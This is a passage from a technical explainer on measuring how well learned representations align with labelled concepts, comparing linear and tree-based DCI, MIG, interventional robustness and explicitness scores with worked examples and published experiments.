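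A linear probe gives $D = 1$ in this case. Each dimension already predicts its own factor exactly, so including the other one doesn't improve the regression. Joshi and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they mistakenly attribute it to a lack of correlation between a normally distributed factor and its cube. The correlation is $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$.

This advantage is easily lost. If one factor is a linear function of another, as electrical resistance roughly is of temperature, the two are identical after standardising and so are their dimensions. The lasso then has the same tie to break as the trees and can also score 0.83 with five factors. A little noise has a similar effect. Suppose there are only two factors, with a correlation of 0.77, and each has its own dimension with independent noise that has a tenth of the factor's variance. A probe for either factor then uses both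 dimensions, because the other factor's dimension helps to correct the noise. Without a penalty, the row for each dimension has shares of 0.87 and 0.13, and $D$ falls to 0.43 although each dimension encodes only its own factor.

The two kinds of probe also differ when the representation omits the cube. A flexible probe recovers it from the original factor, so accuracy and disentanglement both stay near 1, and Joshi and colleagues consider this correct because the omission loses no information. A linear probe reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.6 for the missing cube. When two factors jointly determine a third, such as their product, none of the measures in the study correctly scored its omission as harmless.

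Regression does have one clear advantage when factors are correlated. In their review of related research, Joshi and colleagues found the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in 25 of 62 papers, more than any other measure. MCC matches each factor with one dimension and averages the absolute correlations. If two dimensions each contain one factor plus half of the other, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, so strong correlation makes the mixture look almost perfect. Linear DCI without a penalty gives $D = 0.08$ in both cases, because the regression has to undo the same mixing.

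### Correlation and intervention

A DCI score measures patterns in the test data, while D1 is about what happens when someone changes a factor. Suppose nearly all the large shapes in a collection are red, giving size and colour a correlation of 0.95, and the labels cover only size and position. Let $M_1$ encode colour and $M_2$ encode position. The probe predicts size from $M_1$ with an $R^2$ of 0.90, and $D = 1$. But if someone enlarges a shape without changing its colour, $M_1$ does not change. Labelling colour as well would expose the error, because $M_1$ would then help to predict two factors, but no label would help if size and colour always changed together.

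The gap is smallest for datasets such as dSprites, which contain every combination of the factors. Comparing two images that differ only in position is then the same as moving the shape, so if predictions are exact over the whole dataset, we know what interventions on the labelled factors would do. Datasets of face photographs do not contain every combination. Even a dataset with every combination covers only the factor values it includes. If it shows shapes only near the centre, a network that separates size from position there may still mix them near the edges. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend testing D1 separately with an intervention-based measure, such as the interventional robustness score by Suter and colleagues. This requires images in which one factor stays fixed while the others change.

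People may also want to intervene on the representation, for example by raising a "positive sentiment" dimension to make a language model write more cheerfully. Alignment doesn't guarantee that this will work. Marconato and colleagues point out that name transfer only covers changing a concept and observing the representation, not the reverse. If someone heats a piece of metal until its colour changes, both the temperature and colour dimensions of an aligned representation change. But overwriting the temperature dimension may leave the colour dimension unchanged.

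In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. The features scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness. Most features were specific to one concept, but a probe generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

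Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its maximum value, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how the concepts changed. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the values of the other three concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlations in its training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features did not explain the side effects.

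The experiment does not test linear DCI directly, since the importances came from a different kind of classifier. Setting features to five times their usual maximum may also put the model in a state it does not normally reach. The autoencoders have far more features than there are concepts, and mixed representations scored high under that condition in simulations by Joshi and colleagues. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against using a high $D$ to predict the effect of changing a feature. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the features that detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output. If so, the features could be aligned in the sense of D1 and D2 and still be useless for controlling the output.

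### Whose concepts the labels describe

Every result so far is about alignment with the labels. If a person's concept of size always rises with the labelled size and depends on nothing else, then a dimension aligned with the label is also aligned with the person's concept, because a monotonic function of a monotonic function is monotonic. This argument fails when the person's concept combines several labels. A dataset might give the height and width of each rectangle, while the person thinks in terms of area and elongation. A representation that copies height and width gets a perfect score, but it isn't aligned with the person's concepts, because enlarging the area while keeping the elongation fixed changes both dimensions.

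Marconato and colleagues doubt that the usual sources of labels solve this problem. Crowd workers lack the expertise for fields such as medical diagnosis. Labels that researchers gather from online resources or language models may omit a concept the person needs, or merge different meanings of the same word. Researchers could address the problem directly by asking the intended user to label the test images and computing the scores from those labels. With ten concepts and 500 images, roughly the minimum mentioned earlier for a stable score, that person would have to make 5,000 judgements. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on generic labels first and then asking the person only about the concepts that seem least aligned. They leave open how to estimate alignment before the person has labelled anything.

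## Why do linear probes miss relationships that are monotonic but not linear?

Condition D2 allows a dimension to follow any curve that always rises or always falls, but a linear probe can only fit a straight line. An aligned representation can therefore get a low linear DCI score. Marconato and colleagues (2023) call this the method's main downside. Under the conditions in the previous section, accurate linear predictions with one factor per dimension still imply alignment. A nonlinear relationship lowers only the accuracy score if the factors are independent, but it can also lower disentanglement if they are correlated.

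### How accuracy falls as the curve steepens

Suppose a shape's horizontal position $G$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and one dimension encodes it without noise as

$$M = G^p.$$

For $p = 1$ this is a straight line. For larger $p$, $M$ stays near zero for shapes on the left and rises steeply for those on the right. The dimension depends only on position and always increases with it, so it satisfies D1 and D2 for every positive $p$.

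With a single input, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $G$ and $M$. The average of $G^k$ is $1/(k+1)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G, M) = \frac{1}{p+2} - \frac{1}{2(p+1)} = \frac{p}{2(p+1)(p+2)},$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \frac{1}{2p+1} - \frac{1}{(p+1)^2} = \frac{p^2}{(2p+1)(p+1)^2}.$$

The variance of $G$ is $1/12$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,M)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(G)\,\mathrm{Var}(M)} = \frac{3(2p+1)}{(p+2)^2}.$$

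The relative error that Eastwood and Williams report is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which simplifies to $|p-1|/(p+2)$.

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Relative error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| $1 - 6 \cdot \text{MSE}$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank correlation stays at 1 because it compares only the order of the values, but $R^2$ tends to zero as $p$ grows. At $p = 9$, the best line is $\hat G = 0.40 + 0.96M$. For any shape in the left half of the image, $M$ is below 0.002, so the probe predicts a position of about 0.40. At the right edge, it predicts 1.36.

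The loss also depends on which factor values occur in the test images. Squaring a factor that runs from 0 to 1 gives an $R^2$ of 0.94. Squaring the six dSprites sizes, which run from 0.5 to 1, gives 0.99, because the curve is nearly straight over that shorter range.

### Why networks learn curved dimensions

Common training methods favour curved relationships between factors and the dimensions that encode them. A standard variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained with a term that pushes its dimensions towards a standard normal distribution. If a factor is uniform, the only increasing function that gives its dimension exactly this distribution is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is nearly straight in the middle and steep at both ends. A VAE could therefore separate the factors perfectly and match its target distribution, but a linear probe would still have an $R^2$ of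 $3/\pi \approx 0.95$ and a relative error of 0.21 for every uniform factor.

GlanceNets have a similar feature. To learn from labelled concepts, Marconato and colleagues rescale each label $g$ to lie between 0 and 1 and compare it with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the dimension's value. Their loss, the cross-entropy, is smallest when $\sigma(z) = g$, or equivalently

$$z = \ln\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

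If training achieved this exactly, each dimension would rise with its own concept and depend on nothing else. For a uniformly distributed concept, linear DCI would still give an $R^2$ of only $9/\pi^2 \approx 0.91$ when computed from $z$, whereas computing it from $\sigma(z)$ would give 1. In practice, the other training terms pull $z$ away from this curve.

### Should a curve lower the score?

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should penalise non-linear relationships. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) argues that a robust measure should hardly react to non-linearity, since it is common in realistic data. Carbonneau and colleagues agree for most applications, but consider measures that penalise non-linearity the best choice when an application needs a linear relationship. They also note that a monotonic relationship, even a curved one,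 lets people navigate a representation intuitively.

Linearity can matter for concept-based classifiers. GlanceNets, for example, compute each class score as a weighted sum of the representation's dimensions. If one dimension is the ninth power of a shape's position, moving the shape from 0 to 0.5 barely changes any class score, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 changes the scores a lot. An explanation that lists "position" with a single weight would not show this difference.

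Steep curves also make name transfer harder. Someone who moves the shape across the left half of the image would see the displayed value change only from 0.000 to 0.002, which a little noise would hide. D2 counts this dimension as monotonic, although an application can tighten the condition. Still, $R^2$ is a poor measure of how hard a curve is for people to follow. Relabeling the axis of a noiseless curved dimension would make it as easy to read as a straight one without changing $R^2$.

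### Independent factors

If the factors are independent and each dimension depends on a different one, the dimensions are also independent of one another. Each dimension then has zero covariance with every factor except its own. With standardised data, the regression separates into one small problem per dimension, and each coefficient equals the correlation between the dimension and the factor. If position is encoded by its ninth power and size and colour by straight lines, the coefficient matrix is

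$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.69 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row and column has one non-zero entry, so $D = C = 1$ and only the accuracy falls. An L1 penalty shrinks the three non-zero entries but leaves the pattern unchanged unless it is strong enough to set one of them to zero.

Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed this with artificial representations. They encoded each factor in its own dimension, using an almost straight line that they gradually bent into a tangent curve, flat in the middle and very steep at both ends. Under their formula, the $R^2$ of the best straight line falls from almost 1 to about 0.32. The lasso's accuracy score worsened as the curve became steeper, but its disentanglement and completeness scores remained accurate.

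They attribute the accurate scores to the curve being monotonic, but the independence of the factors also matters. A rising function of a factor always correlates positively with it, so its coefficient isn't zero. Independence keeps all the other coefficients at zero. A U-shaped dimension can have no correlation with its factor, in which case the relationship doesn't appear in $B$.

Joshi and colleagues also found that disentanglement stayed nearly constant as they blended a linear encoding into a curved one. Their main experiment on correlated factors used only linear encodings, so it did not test curvature and correlation together. They recommend relying on $R^2$ when factors are correlated, but this works poorly for curved dimensions if the probe is linear, because curvature affects $R^2$ more directly than it affects the other scores.

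Even with independent factors, a small sample can lower $D$ when the dimensions are curved. A linear probe can't predict a factor exactly from a curved dimension, and the other dimensions fit some of the remaining error by chance. A straight, noiseless dimension leaves no such error. When five factors are each encoded by their ninth power and the probe is fitted to 500 images with no penalty, the chance coefficients average about 0.026, and a typical row scores only 0.65. With 10,000 images, it scores 0.88.

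### Correlated factors

Now suppose that size and position both have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of 0.5, so that larger shapes tend to be further to the right. One dimension encodes size as its cube and the other copies position:

$$M_1 = \text{size}^3, \qquad M_2 = \text{position}.$$

This representation is aligned. After standardising, $M_1$ has a correlation of 0.775 with size and 0.387 with $M_2$. $M_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with size. Without a penalty, the coefficients for predicting size solve

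$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.387 \\ 0.387 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.775 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $w_1 \approx 0.68$ and $w_2 \approx 0.24$. Position needs only $M_2$, so

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0 \\ 0.24 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row scores 1 and the second only 0.30. Their weighted average is $D \approx 0.55$, and completeness is 0.59.

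The probe uses $M_2$ to compensate for the poor fit of the straight line. For a shape whose size is one standard deviation above average, the standardised value of $M_1$ is only $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$, because the cube's standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}$. A probe that used $M_1$ alone would predict a size of 0.2 instead of 1. Such shapes have an average position of 0.5, so adding some of $M_2$ raises the prediction. With both dimensions, the average prediction for these shapes is about 0.29. $M_2$ contains no information about size beyond what is in $M_1$, but it improves the prediction because a linear probe cannot undo the cube.

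The effect grows with the correlation between the factors:

| Correlation of size and position | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of $M_2$ for size | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| $D$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| $R^2$ for size | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Disentanglement falls while accuracy rises. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that $M_2$ mixes the two concepts. If $M_1$ encoded size linearly and without noise, $D$ would be 1 at every correlation in the table. The cube therefore has much the same effect as the noise in the earlier example of correlated factors.

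More data would not help, because these are the coefficients for an unlimited sample. A penalty helps only if it is strong. At a correlation of 0.5, removing the coefficient of 0.24 requires a penalty of about 0.33, which lowers the $R^2$ for size from 0.65 to 0.49. Converting to a forward model, as described earlier, identifies the right dimension, giving $M_2$ a score of 1 and $M_1$ 0.30, but the overall $D$ remains 0.55.

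Factors in natural data such as photographs are often correlated. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of the type and colour of fruit. A low linear $D$ on such data can come from dimensions that mix factors, from noise, or from curved relationships between dimensions and factors.

### Why $R^2$ cannot identify a curve

A single $R^2$ value doesn't show why a probe fails. For a uniform position between 0 and 1, each of the following dimensions gives an $R^2$ of 0.84.

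| Dimension | Aligned? | Errors plotted against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| position³ | yes | a thin arch |
| position + noise with standard deviation 0.126 | yes | a cloud with little trend |
| distance from the point 0.24 | no | two branches that merge into one |

The third dimension falls from the left edge to 0.24 and then rises. It takes the same value for shapes at 0.04 and 0.44, so its value alone does not show which of these positions a shape is in. The accuracy score does not distinguish this failure of alignment from a harmless monotonic curve.

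A *residual plot* distinguishes these three cases. It plots the label minus the prediction on the vertical axis against the prediction on the horizontal axis for each test image. For the cube, the points lie on one curve. The error starts at −0.27, rises to 0.13 and falls to −0.20, so the prediction determines the error exactly. For the noisy copy, the errors scatter widely at every prediction. For the third dimension, images with the same prediction can have two different errors. At a prediction of about 0.41, for example, the error is −0.41 for shapes at the left edge and 0.07 for shapes near the middle.

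The horizontal axis should show the prediction, not the true label. Noise makes a regression predict values too close to the average, so the errors slope upwards against the label even when the relationship is linear. When a probe uses several dimensions, plotting the errors against each one separately is useful. In the example of correlated factors, a plot against $M_1$ would reveal the cube.

Residual plots have limits too, since an unlabelled concept can look like random noise. Comparing the linear probe with a more flexible one also helps, because a flexible probe can recover position exactly from its cube but not from either of the other two dimensions. But it could also recover a factor from a scrambled dimension, so its success doesn't show that the relationship is monotonic. Rank correlations test for monotonicity more directly.

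### The teapot experiment

For the 2018 teapot experiment, Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 colour images, each 64 by 64 pixels, with no background and the same lighting. Five factors varied independently and uniformly: azimuth (the viewing angle around the teapot, 0 to 360 degrees), elevation (0 to 90 degrees), and the amounts of red, green and blue.

They split the images into 160,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They then removed from all three sets the images of reddish teapots seen from more than 45 degrees above, so they could later test the models on unfamiliar combinations. This left 142,927 images for training and 17,854 in each of the other sets.

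They trained four models with ten dimensions each:

- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the linear combinations of pixels that vary most;
- a VAE;
- a β-VAE, which puts more weight on the VAE's target distribution, here by a factor of six;
- InfoGAN, in which one network generates images from a list of codes while another learns to recover the codes from the images.

The last three models used the same network architectures. For each model, Eastwood and Williams fitted a lasso and a random forest of ten trees. They chose the lasso's penalty and the depth of the trees by validation error. A dimension's importance in the forest depends on how many training cases the trees split using that dimension.

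| | Lasso: $D$ | $C$ | Error | Forest: $D$ | $C$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the lowest error by a wide margin with the lasso, but both VAEs do better than it with the forest. Someone choosing the most informative representation would therefore pick a different model depending on the probe.

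The errors for each factor help to explain the change. Each cell gives the lasso's error, then the forest's.

| | Azimuth | Elevation | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.83, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.32, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.28 |
| VAE | 0.61, 0.14 | 0.60, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.06 | 0.21, 0.06 |
| β-VAE | 0.80, 0.18 | 0.41, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.08 | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.18, 0.08 |
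| InfoGAN | 0.48, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.07 | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.10 |

The azimuth errors are not evidence about monotonic curves, because azimuth is a circular angle and no single dimension can represent one without a jump. Even with a perfect pair of sine and cosine dimensions, a linear probe would reach an $R^2$ of only $6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$, or an error of 0.63, which is close to the VAE's error of 0.61. Carbonneau and colleagues tested such pairs for four angles and found an accuracy score of 0.6 with the lasso and 1.0 with a forest.

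InfoGAN has the lowest lasso error even without azimuth. Its average over the other four factors is 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the β-VAE and 0.31 for the VAE. With the forest, InfoGAN's error is higher, at 0.10 compared with about 0.08 for both VAEs. Eastwood and Williams plotted each factor against its most important dimension and found mostly straight lines for InfoGAN, except for azimuth. The VAEs contained slightly more information about these factors, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully use.

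The VAE's lasso errors for the three colours, 0.21 to 0.23, are close to the 0.21 calculated earlier for a uniform factor encoded in a normally distributed dimension. This suggests that the VAE's training target caused much of the colour error, although noise and mixing could produce similar values.

The change is largest for elevation, where the VAE's error falls from 0.60 with the lasso to 0.09 with the forest, so $R^2$ rises from 0.64 to 0.99. A power curve would need an exponent of about 5.5 to produce the lasso's error. But the VAE spreads elevation over several dimensions rather than storing it in a single curved one. Its completeness for elevation is 0.37 with the lasso and 0.61 with the forest, equivalent to about 4.3 and 2.5 dimensions.

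The lasso did even worse on the reddish teapots that Eastwood and Williams had held back. Its error when predicting elevation from the VAE's representation was 1.11, compared with 0.13 for the random forest. The VAE still encoded elevation in these unfamiliar images, but the linear probe could not predict it accurately.

The VAE's disentanglement score $D$ also changes with the probe, from 0.67 with the lasso to 0.86 with the forest. Monotonic curvature alone cannot explain this difference, because it leaves $D$ at 1 in a large sample when the factors are independent. Removing the reddish teapots did introduce a correlation of about −0.11 between red and elevation, but a rough calculation like the one for size and position suggests that this would lower $D$ by only a few hundredths.

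$D$ rises by between 0.16 and 0.24 from the lasso to the forest for all four models, including InfoGAN, so the increase isn't specific to models with curved dimensions. Part of it may come from how the two probes measure importance. A forest's importances may favour the dominant factor in each row more strongly than the lasso's absolute coefficients do, as squared coefficients would. Dimensions that combine factors non-linearly, or that rise and then fall, could also contribute. Eastwood and Williams did not separate these explanations. Recomputing the lasso's $D$ from squared coefficients would help estimate how much of the increase comes from the definition of importance.

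## Which other measures handle non-linear relationships, and at what cost?

Replacing the lasso with decision trees stops the score from penalising dimensions that relate non-linearly to a concept, but removes the method's only test of condition D2. Some alternatives measure D1 and D2 separately. Others let the probe fit a curve, as long as the curve only rises or only falls.

### Tree-based DCI

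A regression tree predicts a factor by repeatedly splitting the images into two groups. At each step, the fitting algorithm tries every dimension and threshold, and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error of predicting each group's average. A random forest fits each tree to a different random sample of the images. The importance of $M_j$ for a factor is the total reduction in error from all splits on $M_j$, weighted by the number of images in each split and averaged over the trees. These importances replace the absolute coefficients in $B$, and the entropy formulas stay the same.

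Trees handle monotonic curves well because each split depends only on the order of the values. For example, if a factor has ten equally common levels and a dimension copies the level, the first split separates levels 1 to 5 from levels 6 to 10 and explains 76% of the variance. If the dimension holds the level's ninth power instead, the thresholds change, but every split produces the same groups, so the accuracy and the importances stay the same.

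Trees can also help when factors are correlated. In the earlier example, a dimension that encoded size as its cube lowered the linear $D$ to 0.55. A tree with every dimension available at each split predicts size from the cube alone, which gives $D = 1$. Some forests have only a random subset of dimensions available at each split, so they sometimes have to use position as a substitute for size, which lowers $D$ again.

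However, trees can also fit encodings that nobody could follow. Suppose a dimension takes the values 4, 9, 1, 7, 3, 10, 6, 2, 8 and 5 for levels 1 to 10. The rank correlation between the level and the dimension is about 0.07, so the dimension shows almost no overall tendency to rise or fall with the level. A tree can still separate the ten levels with nine splits and predict each one perfectly. If the other dimensions are just as specific to their own factors, tree-based DCI gives the representation a perfect score.

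Carbonneau and colleagues found the same with their sine and cosine pairs, which are not monotonic but got a perfect disentanglement score with the forest. They still recommend forest-based DCI as the best all-round measure, partly because it can capture relationships of any shape. That is a good reason to use it for measuring disentanglement, but alignment also requires D2.

Forests are also more demanding to use. Carbonneau and colleagues found them by far the slowest of the measures they implemented, and forests needed more data than the lasso for a stable score. Researchers have to tune the forest by cross-validation, because a forest that overfits can make a representation look more mixed than it is.

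### Explicitness and the loss-capacity curve

Researchers can measure how complex a probe has to be to predict a factor, instead of choosing one probe. The DCI-ES framework of Eastwood and colleagues adds explicitness ($E$) and size ($S = K/L$, the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions) to the three original scores. To compute explicitness, they train probes of increasing capacity, such as trees of increasing depth, and plot each probe's test error against its capacity in a *loss-capacity curve*. If the error is low even for the lowest-capacity probes, the factor is easy to read out.

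Let $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_T$ be the capacities and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T$ the errors. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the lowest error that this representation reaches, at step $t_{\min}$. The area between the curve and this lowest error is

$$A = \sum_{t=2}^{t_{\min}} \Big(\tfrac12(\ell_{t-1} + \ell_t) - \ell_{\min}\Big)(\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1}),$$

and explicitness is

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{best}})}.$$

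Here $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the error of a baseline such as always predicting the average, and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest possible error, usually 0. $E$ is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls linearly from $\ell_{\text{base}}$ to $\ell_{\text{best}}$ as the probe's capacity grows.

For the ten-level factor, the table gives the share of variance that a single tree explains at each depth when each split is the best one available at that step.

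| Depth of the tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight copy or ninth power | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Scrambled order | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.40 |

Tree-based DCI gives both encodings a perfect score, while explicitness separates them clearly and does not penalise the curve. But explicitness isn't a test of D2, because a low $E$ has other possible causes, such as mixing that a tree can undo only with many splits. A high $E$ can also mislead, because the formula compares each representation with its own lowest error. Pure noise gets an $E$ of 1, since no probe can use it and its error therefore doesn't fall as probe capacity increases. Explicitness therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

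Neural-network probes have no coefficients or splits to inspect, so Eastwood and colleagues compute $D$ and $C$ for them with an importance measure called SAGE. SAGE first hides all the dimensions from a trained probe by replacing their values with values from other images. It then reveals the dimensions one at a time in random order and records how much each one reduces the error. A dimension's importance is the average reduction in error over many orders and images.

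SAGE averages over images, so the earlier theorem about non-linear probes may not apply to it. Split-based importances avoid this problem, but a forest's predictions are step functions that cannot be inverted, so the theorem doesn't formally cover forests.

### Mixed labels and raw pixels

Eastwood and colleagues tested DCI-ES on two datasets. MPI3D has about a million photographs of a robotic arm, labelled with seven factors, and Cars3D has about 17,500 rendered images of cars, labelled with three. The first neural-network probe was linear, and the rest had two hidden layers of increasing width. The forests had 100 trees with depths from 1 to 32. The table shows some of the MPI3D results, with the neural-network score before the forest score in each cell.

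| Representation | $D$ | Accuracy | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with a little noise | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Labels mixed evenly by a linear map | 0.13, 0.17 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.72 |
| VAE, 10 dimensions | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.65 |
| β-VAE, 10 dimensions | 0.46, 0.39 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.74, 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.80 |

The evenly mixed labels from earlier show that explicitness and disentanglement are different properties. Their $E$ is 1.0 with neural network probes because the simplest of these probes is linear. With forests, $E$ falls to 0.72 because a tree splits on one dimension at a time and needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum.

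Comparing $D$ between representations of very different sizes is unsafe, even with the same probe. A forest gives raw pixels a $D$ of 0.84, more than twice the β-VAE's score. That score would mean that a typical pixel helps to predict only 1.4 of the seven factors, yet changing the object, the camera height or the arm's position changes many of the same pixels. The score is probably high because an image contains over 12,000 pixel values, so the trees for different factors rarely use the same ones. Mixed representations with many spare dimensions also scored high in the simulations by Joshi and colleagues described earlier. On Cars3D, the pixels had a higher $D$ than either VAE with every kind of probe, including neural networks.

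Explicitness also depends on the size of the representation. Among autoencoders trained on MPI3D, $E$ rose from 0.72 with ten dimensions to 0.93 with 500, although both contained nearly all the information about the factors. A linear probe on 500 dimensions has many more coefficients, so it starts with a lower error. Measuring capacity on a logarithmic instead of a linear scale also changes $E$, although in these tests it affected the ranking of representations only for raw pixels with neural-network probes.

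Eastwood and colleagues tested whether explicitness is useful in practice by training 30 autoencoders and VAEs on MPI3D and testing each representation on 14 new tasks. Seven tasks were to predict random weighted sums of the factors, and seven were to decide whether a factor was above its median. With linear probes for the tasks, explicitness correlated with average performance at 0.96, compared with 0.15 for $D$. With forests of limited depth, the correlations were 0.88 for explicitness and 0.80 for $D$, though $D$ had a slightly higher rank correlation.

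The 0.96 is not very surprising, because any representation from which a linear probe can predict the factors also lets a linear probe predict their weighted sums. Performance on the tasks therefore depends on almost the same property that $E$ measures. Good performance on later tasks also doesn't imply alignment. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) found that image and speech models with similar task performance could differ substantially in disentanglement.

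### Measuring D1 separately

Besides the interventional robustness score (IRS) mentioned earlier, Marconato and colleagues suggest the mutual information gap (MIG) or DCI-ES for measuring D1.

IRS estimates the distances in the first section's definition of disentanglement. It fixes one factor, sets the others to new values and measures how far the dimension's average shifts. It keeps the largest shift for each value of the fixed factor, then averages these shifts, giving common values more weight.

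For example, let size and position both be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $M_1 = \text{size} + 0.2 \cdot \text{position}$. Moving the shape to either edge of the image with size fixed shifts $M_1$ by 0.1 from its average, while changing the size with position fixed shifts it by up to 0.5. The dimension therefore belongs to size, but the distance of 0.1 shows that position also affects it. A final rescaling makes 1 the best score.

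IRS assumes no particular shape for the relationship, so the ninth power and the scrambled order both satisfy IRS. It also examines dimensions that a probe would ignore. For example, linear DCI gave no weight to a spare dimension equal to size times position, but IRS detects that this dimension still depends on position when size is fixed.

Collections of ordinary photographs rarely include the images that IRS needs. For continuous factors, researchers also have to treat nearby values as equal. When Carbonneau and colleagues divided each factor into ten ranges, exact copies of the factors scored only about 0.9. IRS fell steadily as they added independent noise, which D1 allows, and it was unreliable when some factors had no labels. IRS and the other intervention-based measures also stayed high as they gradually mixed pairs of factors, so a high IRS is weaker evidence than its definition suggests.

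MIG uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. After dividing the factor and the dimension into ranges, or bins, it is

$$I(G_i; M_j) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the share of images with the factor in bin $a$ and the dimension in bin $b$. For each factor, MIG takes the dimension with the most mutual information, subtracts the value for the runner-up, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The final score is the average over factors.

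MIG is a poor test of D1, because the gap concerns how many dimensions encode a factor, not how many factors a dimension encodes. It can therefore be wrong in both directions:

- If two dimensions are exact copies of size, the gap for size is zero, although the definition of alignment allows copies. In the tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, MIG was 0.0 when every factor had two copies and also when every factor had four.
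- Suppose size and position have only two values each, 0 and 1. Let $M_1 = \text{size} + 2 \cdot \text{position}$ and let $M_2$ be noise. The value of $M_1$ determines both factors and $M_2$ says nothing about either, so MIG is 1. But $M_1$ mixes the two factors, and linear DCI gives $D = 0.08$.

A variant called MIG-sup fits D1 better. For each dimension, it computes the mutual information with every factor and takes the gap between the two highest values. It scored 1.0 on both sets of copies. However, dimensions that encode no labelled factor also count towards the average unless researchers set a threshold to exclude them.

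Both versions of the gap also depend on how the values are binned. With a uniform factor, ten bins of equal width and $M = G^9$, 77% of the images fall into the lowest bin of $M$. MIG then drops from 1 to about 0.28, even though the dimension determines the factor exactly. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same weakness with their tangent-shaped curve. Using bins that each hold the same number of images solves the problem for noiseless monotonic curves, because these bins depend only on the order of the values.

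### Measuring D2 separately

For D2, Marconato and colleagues propose a rank correlation between two sets of squared distances. They take pairs of values $g$ and $g'$ of a factor, hold the other factors fixed, and compare

$$(g - g')^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \big\lVert E[M \mid do(G_i = g)] - E[M \mid do(G_i = g')] \big\rVert^2 .$$

The notation $do(G_i = g)$ means setting the factor $G_i$ to the value $g$. The second expression is the squared distance between the average representations, across all the dimensions that people are supposed to understand. If only one dimension responds to the factor, this distance equals the squared change in that dimension's average.

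This test can penalise an aligned representation. Suppose a dimension $M$ encodes a factor $G$ as $M = G^9$. The factor values 0.1 and 0.5 are further apart than 0.9 and 1.0, but $M$ changes by only 0.002 between the first two and by 0.61 between the last two. The rank correlation between distances in $G$ and distances in $M$ is therefore below 1, even though $M$ always rises with $G$. Over a continuous range, only a linear relationship keeps all the distances in order, so the test still favours linear relationships, which is what makes linear DCI unsatisfactory.

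Comparing the values themselves avoids this. The table shows both versions for a factor with the five levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Dimension | Monotonic? | Rank correlation of distances | Rank correlation of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $G^2$ | yes | 0.83 | 1 |
| $G^9$ | yes | 0.71 | 1 |
| $G$ with the top two levels swapped | no | 0.72 | 0.90 |

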